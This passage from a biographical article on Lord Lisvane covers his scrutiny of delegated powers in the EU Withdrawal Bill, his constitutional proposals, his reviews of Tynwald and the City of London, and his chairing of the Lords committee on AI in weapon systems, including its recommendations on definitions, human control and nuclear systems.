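The amendment passed by 349 votes to 221. Most of the votes in favour came from Labour and the Liberal Democrats, but 86 crossbenchers and 13 Conservatives also backed it (BrexitCentral, *House of Lords defeats Government 14 times on the EU Withdrawal Bill*). In June MPs rejected it by 320 to 305, along with matching changes to two other clauses (Full Fact, *Brexit bill*). Lisvane told peers that nobody in the Commons had dealt with his point about a definition, but he did not ask them to insist on the amendment (Parallel Parliament, *European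 Union (Withdrawal) Bill*, 2018), and the word "appropriate" stayed in the Act.

He had slightly more success on who should choose the procedure for approving regulations. The bill often let ministers decide whether their own regulations needed a vote in both Houses. A Commons committee could recommend a vote, but ministers could ignore it. Lisvane proposed that a recommendation from a committee of either House should stand unless that House overturned it within five sitting days. He credited the drafting to the Delegated Powers Committee. Peers agreed to the proposal, but MPs again refused.

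The government then gave the Lords a sifting committee too, and required ministers to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation. David Davis, the Brexit Secretary, insisted that the system had teeth, but Lisvane said that it still needed "significant dental work". In the 1990s Davis, as Europe minister, had taken up a protocol on national parliaments that Lisvane had devised for the Amsterdam treaty.

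Lisvane won outright on a narrower point. Clause 9, on carrying out the withdrawal agreement, would have let ministers amend the Withdrawal Act itself. He proposed removing this power, and Lord Callanan, the minister handling the bill, added his name to the amendment. The government also dropped clause 8, which Lisvane had criticised for allowing ministers to impose taxes by regulations. According to the Institute for Government's *EU Withdrawal Bill*, the official reason was that ministers had found they did not need the clause.

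Lisvane made less progress on what he called tertiary legislation. Ministers could transfer their new powers to other bodies, such as regulators of banking or medicines, whose rules might never come before Parliament or even be published. Callanan answered that both Houses would have to approve each transfer. Lisvane pointed out that Parliament would still have no control over what the body did afterwards. But he accepted that financial regulators needed lasting powers, and he settled for urging ministers to define them narrowly.

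### His remedies and the case for flexibility

Lisvane's main remedy is to put policy and principle in the bill, where members can amend them. That requires ministers to settle the policy first. He also wants them to publish more bills in draft, so that a committee of both Houses can hear from the people affected before the government commits to the wording.

Lisvane told the Hansard Society podcast in 2023 that the purpose clause is his "hobbyhorse". Each part of a bill would open with a plain-English statement of its aim. MPs who are not experts could then debate whether the aim is worth pursuing instead of getting lost in the drafting, and judges would have better evidence of what Parliament intended. But a court would have to choose between the purpose clause and the detailed provisions if they conflicted, and ministers would be tempted to write purposes too bland for anyone to oppose.

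The government's case is strongest on small changes. Baroness Goldie, speaking for the government in 2018, said that even laws on sensitive subjects needed many trivial corrections, such as changing "other Member States" to "Member States", and that voting on each one would waste scarce time before exit day. Lisvane largely accepted this. He agreed there was no time for the most demanding form of scrutiny, and his sifting plan would have reserved votes for the instruments that deserved them.

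Ministers have also asked for flexibility on policy they have not finished making. In a letter to two Lords committees, the Leader of the Commons wrote that greater flexibility might be needed "as part of an emerging policy response". Lisvane replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023), that ministers should legislate only after they had agreed the policy. He is right about ordinary reforms, since a minister who does not yet know what a law should say can usually wait. In a real emergency, ministers may have to act before they have agreed the policy, and a power that expires after a fixed time is then more useful than his rule.

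Ministers would have to give up some convenient powers, but none of this requires a new constitution. In 2022 Lisvane suggested that peers could press the government by repeatedly sending bills back to the Commons. He recalled that the bill on corporate manslaughter had gone through ten such exchanges. This was bolder than his approach in 2018, when he gave way on the word "necessary" after one exchange. By January 2023 he admitted to "a feeling of helplessness", and he joked that Lord Judge's long war on Henry VIII powers had inflicted few casualties.

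The problem has outlasted the Conservative governments Lisvane was criticising. Lord Hermer, Labour's Attorney General, has said that the balance had tipped too far towards delegated legislation. The Hansard Society has nevertheless criticised his government colleagues for adding a major new power to a bill at the last stage of its passage. In a separate briefing, the society found three Henry VIII powers in the assisted dying bill.

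### The Lords and the constitution

On the same podcast, Lisvane listed what he saw as signs of constitutional decay, including the unlawful suspension of Parliament in 2019 and ministers who changed jobs every year. He still opposes a written constitution. He once drove to Oxford to debate the question with a retired senior judge, and on the way they found that they agreed and could not remember who was supposed to argue which side. He thinks a Prime Minister could fix most of the faults by behaving differently, starting immediately.

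He makes an exception for appointments to the Lords. The commission that vets nominees can only advise, and he would put it on a statutory footing so that Prime Ministers could not overrule it. He would also appoint roughly one new peer for every two who leave, until the House was no larger than the Commons. His interviewer, Mark D'Arcy, objected that a new Prime Minister would have little reason to give up such a useful power. Lisvane thought, perhaps optimistically, that the credit for doing so might be worth more than the power.

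The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) has since ended the remaining hereditary peers' right to sit, but the Prime Minister's power to appoint members is still debated. In July 2026 the Lord Speaker, Lord Forsyth, called for tougher vetting and some restraint on that power, according to the Hansard Society (2026).

Lisvane's most ambitious proposal grew out of a dispute in 2015 over whether English MPs should have a veto on laws that applied only to England. The government planned to introduce the veto through the Commons' own rules. Lisvane wanted a joint committee to examine the plan, and he warned that putting it in an Act would involve the courts in Parliament's business. The rules were so complicated that he had to apologise to peers for getting one of them wrong.

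That July the Marquess of Salisbury, a former Leader of the Lords, convened the Constitution Reform Group to work out a more coherent settlement. Lisvane joined its steering committee and introduced its Act of Union Bill on 9 October 2018. The bill would have:

- treated England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as self-determining nations that choose to pool some of their powers, and are free to leave
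- listed the subjects reserved to the UK Parliament and left the rest to each nation
- shared out public money according to need and resources
- taken effect only after a referendum with a majority in every part of the UK, with voters in England also choosing whether to have their own parliament.

Lisvane (2018), in *The Act of Union Bill*, insisted that the bill was "not a written constitution". It left the courts and other working institutions alone and relied on later Acts for much of the detail. The political scientist Michael Keating (2018), in *Building the Union Again. The New Act of Union*, noted that the bill preserved the sovereignty of the UK Parliament, which could amend or repeal the whole settlement. He called this a "glaring contradiction" of the promise of sovereignty to the nations.

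The clause that Keating disliked also makes the bill compatible with Lisvane's views. A written constitution normally binds the legislature, but this bill would not have done so. Lisvane has said that some codification might help, and the bill would have codified a great deal. Because Westminster would not have been bound, it could have withdrawn the bill's guarantees to Scotland or Wales, although a referendum would have made that politically hard.

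The bill never got beyond its formal first reading, as UK Parliament's *Act of Union Bill [HL]* (2018) shows. Lisvane had expected this, having watched private members' bills fail for 45 years. In January 2019 he opened a Lords debate on how Brexit might affect the Union. The House of Lords Library's *Leaving the European Union* (2019) set out the background to the debate.

### Reviews of Tynwald and the City of London

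Lisvane has had more practical effect on a smaller parliament, the Isle of Man's Tynwald, which he reviewed in 2016. He chose the witnesses and took their evidence in sittings streamed online. According to Manx Radio's *No overnight changes to Tynwald after report*, he found too many members holding posts in government departments and too few women, and he wanted a new way of electing the Legislative Council, the upper chamber. Departmental posts matter more in Tynwald than at Westminster. In *Lisvane's legacy*, Edge (2020) notes that independents won 21 of the 24 seats in the lower house in 2016, so a government has few party loyalties to rely on and jobs are one of the ways it can build support.

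Tynwald passed nine of 14 proposals based on his report, including a change to how members elect the Chief Minister, but refused to stop the Legislative Council from voting on taxation (Manx Radio's *Nine proposals passed*). It also kept the Lord Bishop's seat. Of the last four recommendations, on scrutiny and law-making, it adopted only one, after amending it. Isle of Man Today's *Tynwald rejects Lisvane reform* reports that members feared blurring the line between government and parliament.

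In 2020 he reviewed the City of London Corporation, the local authority for London's financial district. He recommended far fewer committees and an independent panel to handle complaints about members' conduct. The Corporation set up such a panel the following year.

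## Chairing the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems

The Lords set up its select committee on artificial intelligence in weapon systems on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly, and Lisvane took the chair. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the subject. It was a special inquiry committee, a type the Lords appoints each year to examine a single subject and report within twelve months. Lisvane said on the Hansard Society podcast that the system showed the Lords being "rather nimble" about subjects of rising public concern. But such a committee closes once it has reported, so it cannot ask ministers a year later what they have done.

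### The inquiry

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that twelve other peers sat with Lisvane when the committee questioned the defence procurement minister that September. They included Lord Browne, a former Labour Defence Secretary; Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister; Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces; and the Bishop of Coventry. The committee's two specialist advisers were Professor Dame Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and Cambridge. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had itself submitted evidence, reports in its commentary *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited the military headquarters at Northwood and, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon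 systems*, Cambridge and Scotland.

Lisvane said on the podcast that nobody had asked the committee to design a weapon. He called its work "policy audit", which meant checking the government's policy against what a wide range of experts said. He thought the committee could do this without much technical expertise of its own. Drone Wars UK, however, complained that the members all came from the political and military establishment, and that some seemed to struggle with the technical concepts.

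Houghton had a related worry. He said later that the technical witnesses disagreed so widely about risks and timescales that members never quite lost the feeling that they might be missing "some killer fact". Even an auditor of policy has to decide which expert to believe about whether a weapon will behave predictably, so the two advisers were probably more important than Lisvane's phrase suggests.

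His colleagues described his chairing when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Browne called it "adroit and inclusive". Lord Mitchell, a Labour member, said he had never seen such skill in running a committee and then combining its deliberations. Hamilton thought Lisvane's years with the Commons Defence Committee had given him an advantage over most of the others.

Hamilton's willingness to sign the report is more telling than the thanks peers usually give the chair on these occasions. He had feared that the committee would want to regulate military AI out of existence, and he had no faith in its plans for international law. Houghton joked that he could not remember whether Lisvane had imposed the title, *Proceed with Caution*, or the members had agreed it democratically.

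### The four priorities

The committee published its report on 1 December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. When Lisvane presented it to the Lords, he picked out four priorities: international engagement, a definition of autonomous weapon systems, human control and procurement. The choice was partly his own, since the four headline proposals in the committee's online summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), listed nuclear weapons separately and left out procurement. Lisvane included nuclear weapons under international engagement, which made room for procurement.

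The committee called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It wanted states to agree on the requirements a weapon must meet to comply with international humanitarian law, and to prohibit any that failed. The committee noted that the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding guidance on existing law, and did not choose between them. Lisvane took the same position in his speech. Drone Wars UK overstated the committee's position when it welcomed the call as unequivocal support for a treaty.

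The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and give orders. Lisvane acknowledged that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect the systems against cyberattack. But it would also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. An enemy might hack the software or corrupt its training data, and officers might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

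He put the point more narrowly in an interview with Army Technology. He said AI-enabled intelligence might feed into leaders' decisions, but the committee would not accept "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere". A ban on AI decisions would be easier to negotiate than the committee's ban on any AI in these systems, because it would still allow AI in early warning. However, it would not protect against a false alarm that a human leader believed.

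The definition was meant to make both policy and negotiation possible. The committee proposed two categories:

- A fully autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without an operator doing anything further.
- A partially autonomous one makes some decisions for itself, to a greater or lesser degree, in "critical functions" such as identifying and classifying targets, intercepting them or attacking them.

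Neither category mentions a particular technology. Lisvane told Army Technology that this made the definition "resilient, at least against foreseeable change", and that states would need an agreed way to amend it if something wholly unforeseen appeared. The approach was not unusual. In its evidence, Palantir, an American company that sells software to armed forces, had recommended the US Defense Department's definition, which the committee's first category closely resembles.

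On procurement, the committee heard that the Ministry of Defence was bureaucratic, lacked accountability and knew too little about software and data. It found that the ministry paid its AI staff about half of what private companies offered, which left it short of people able to question a supplier's claims. Lisvane told Army Technology that procurement needed a "complete reset". He said a fast jet or a frigate might take thirty years to get from requirement to deployment, but an AI-enabled weapon might take months. He told the Lords that if this required revolutionary change, "so be it".

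To illustrate the pace of change, Mitchell told peers that the report had mentioned the chip designer Nvidia in a single footnote. Less than five months after publication, Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

### Human control and the Phalanx gun

The remaining priority was human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment. The committee wanted people to remain the moral agents when force is used, and somebody to be legally responsible. It accepted that the right level of control varies with how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where, when and for how long they use it. Operators also need enough knowledge and confidence to overrule the machine. The Bishop of Coventry, standing in for Lisvane at one session, raised evidence that people come to rely too heavily on machines' output, according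 to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

On the podcast, Mark D'Arcy pointed out to Lisvane that a missile may arrive at several times the speed of sound, leaving nobody time to think about whether to shoot it down. Lisvane replied with the example of Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships and can find an incoming missile and fire without a human command. People still decide when to switch it on and what limits to set, he said, and those decisions go through an exacting authorisation process. They set in advance the conditions under which it may fire.

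This works for Phalanx because its crew can predict fairly well what it will meet. An object flying fast towards a warship is almost certainly an attack, and there are few bystanders. Earl Attlee, a Conservative who was not on the committee, described a harder case in the April debate. An officer's drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in the open without camouflage, its crews sitting round campfires some distance away. An officer who had read the intelligence would realise that the crews had given up and that attacking them would probably be unlawful, but a drone might detect only the tanks. Permission given beforehand is a poor substitute for judgement when circumstances can change like this.

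Lisvane did not use his terms entirely consistently. He said on the podcast that a fully autonomous system could not comply with international humanitarian law, yet he regarded Phalanx in automatic mode as properly controlled. Phalanx in that mode seems to fit the committee's definition of full autonomy, unless "lethal force" excludes shooting at missiles. He probably meant that a weapon is unlawful if people have made no decisions about its use at any stage. The committee's definition covers only what a weapon does after somebody has activated it, so a weapon can be fully autonomous in that sense and still be under meaningful human control.

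### The government's reply

Rishi Sunak's government replied in February 2024. Lisvane gave it "two cheers" in April, and listed six things that he welcomed:

- a commitment to meaningful human control throughout a system's life, with accountability that nobody can transfer to a machine
- a willingness to consider a special trade for military AI operators, with licences and regular recertification
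- a promise to put the ministry's ethical principles into practice
- a review of its AI ethics advisory panel, including how open the panel should be
- recognition that the ministry must own its data, and share data with allies
- efforts to make defence AI a more attractive career.

Some of this came from earlier strategies. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence traced the idea of licensed operators to its own 2022 strategy, and it took its position on data from an existing strategy too. The committee's request about the ethics panel had the most tangible result. The committee had said that the ministry's claims of transparency did not match the evidence and asked it to publish the panel's papers. By the time of the debate, the ministry had published the minutes of all six meetings, along with the panel's membership and terms of reference.

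Lisvane then named five gaps. Ministers refused to adopt a definition. They would not commit to an international instrument, because they thought existing law was sufficient. They promised human control of nuclear weapons but would not rule out AI in the systems around them. They agreed to scrutinise suppliers' offers more effectively but did not say how they would set standards for qualities such as data quality and resilience. They accepted that Parliament should hold them to account for military AI but did not explain how.

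The last complaint was the closest to his long campaign over ministerial powers, and the dispute over spending figures illustrates it. The committee had asked for an annual figure for defence spending on AI. The ministry answered that AI was usually one part of a larger system, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens, a crossbencher, agreed that the figure would become impossible to isolate. But the Earl of Minto, the defence minister answering the debate, told peers that the ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the last financial year, and estimated its other AI activity at about £400 million. The ministry could presumably publish similar rough figures each year.

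Mitchell was blunter than his chairman. He called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and complained that the government had ignored his proposal for a formal way to keep the report up to date.

### The dispute over a definition

The ministry had first told the committee that terms such as AWS had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. Browne mocked this in the debate, saying that regulating weapons without even provisional words for them was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and whose existence was a rumour. He pointed out that the committee would have accepted a working definition that changed with the technology. He also cited the evidence of Professor Taddeo, who feared that vague language let unscrupulous states develop such weapons without calling them autonomous.

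Browne answered the fear of obsolescence well, but by then the ministry had a better argument. It replied that campaigners tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. A definition based on a weapon's capabilities might also cover weapons whose controls prevented them from using those capabilities. Minto called an international instrument of the kind the committee wanted "a gift to our adversaries", and added that hostile states could use a definition in negotiations to constrain responsible countries.

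The two sides' underlying disagreement was about that instrument. Lisvane wanted a definition as a step towards an agreement, and the ministry resisted one largely for that reason. The ministry's point about controls has some force, as Phalanx shows, but the committee had proposed to prohibit only weapons that broke the law, not every weapon that met its definition.

Minto assured peers that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Clement-Jones observed that the lack of a definition allowed ministers to say this. Parliament cannot test the assurance without a definition, which seems a sufficient reason to adopt one whether or not a treaty follows.

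### Objections from other peers

Attlee was relaxed about the missing definition, since any wording might leave out developments that nobody had anticipated. He was more worried about jamming, which both sides in Ukraine use to try to cut the link between drones and their operators. He argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use a drone that could choose and attack its own targets if the alternative was a drone that did not work. He thought this would make a treaty very hard to negotiate. Clement-Jones suggested that Attlee had argued against himself, because he had just explained why such drones were dangerous. But both points can be true, since states may adopt full autonomy even when they know its dangers.

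The committee would have to answer that operators can set limits before the link fails, as they do with Phalanx. They might confine a drone to one area, a short period and one type of target. That would preserve some control, though it would not protect the surrendering tank crews in Attlee's example.

Hamilton, a member of the committee, attacked the international proposals. He was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen" to tighten international humanitarian law, and said the committee had heard clear evidence that states did not agree. He also found the campaigners against killer robots inconsistent, because they told members that their objections did not apply to Phalanx. But at least one witness, Verity Coyle, based the distinction on what a system targets. She told the committee that she would ban a system like Phalanx if it targeted humans, the UK Defence Journal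 reported.

Houghton objected to the mood more than to any recommendation. He thought some expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and others made a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one. He considered the use of force by countries like Britain already remarkably well regulated, and asked the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress. He still thought that keeping humans pre-eminent was perhaps the committee's most important finding. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, and declared that he advised three companies with an interest in defence AI.

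Lisvane had only a minute or two to reply and did not take up these arguments. He said that he and the minister would have to "agree to disagree, at least for the time being".

### Where the priorities stand in late 2026

Hamilton's forecast about international law has proved correct so far. Britain's preferred forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The committee had called that preference "surprising", because a year of expert talks there had produced nothing of substance. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the convention's review conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations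 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the last night of drafting. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but to satisfy Russia and the United States they accepted "instrument" in place of "protocol". By half past three in the morning they had also lost the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news report gives the same outcome. Lisvane had asked for early agreement on an effective instrument, but that is at least two years away, and any one country can still block it. The talks could not have produced the committee's nuclear ban either, because the convention does not cover nuclear weapons.

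At home, the commitment to human control remains the committee's clearest success, although ministers had already accepted much of the principle. In April 2024 Labour's spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson, told the Lords that the lack of a definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder. She had sat on Lisvane's committee until her front-bench duties prevented it. Labour came to power that July, but the government still does not appear to have adopted a definition.

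Progress on procurement is difficult to judge. Anderson promised a national armaments director to take charge of it, but the Commons Defence Committee later found that the ministry, despite "pockets of excellence", still treated AI as a "novelty or a niche interest", as Computer Weekly reported. The Lords committee had made much the same complaint about the ministry's skills.

Lisvane ended the 2024 debate by predicting that the Lords would soon need to return to the subject, and said he looked forward to it. He does not appear to have made another substantial speech on AI in weapons since.
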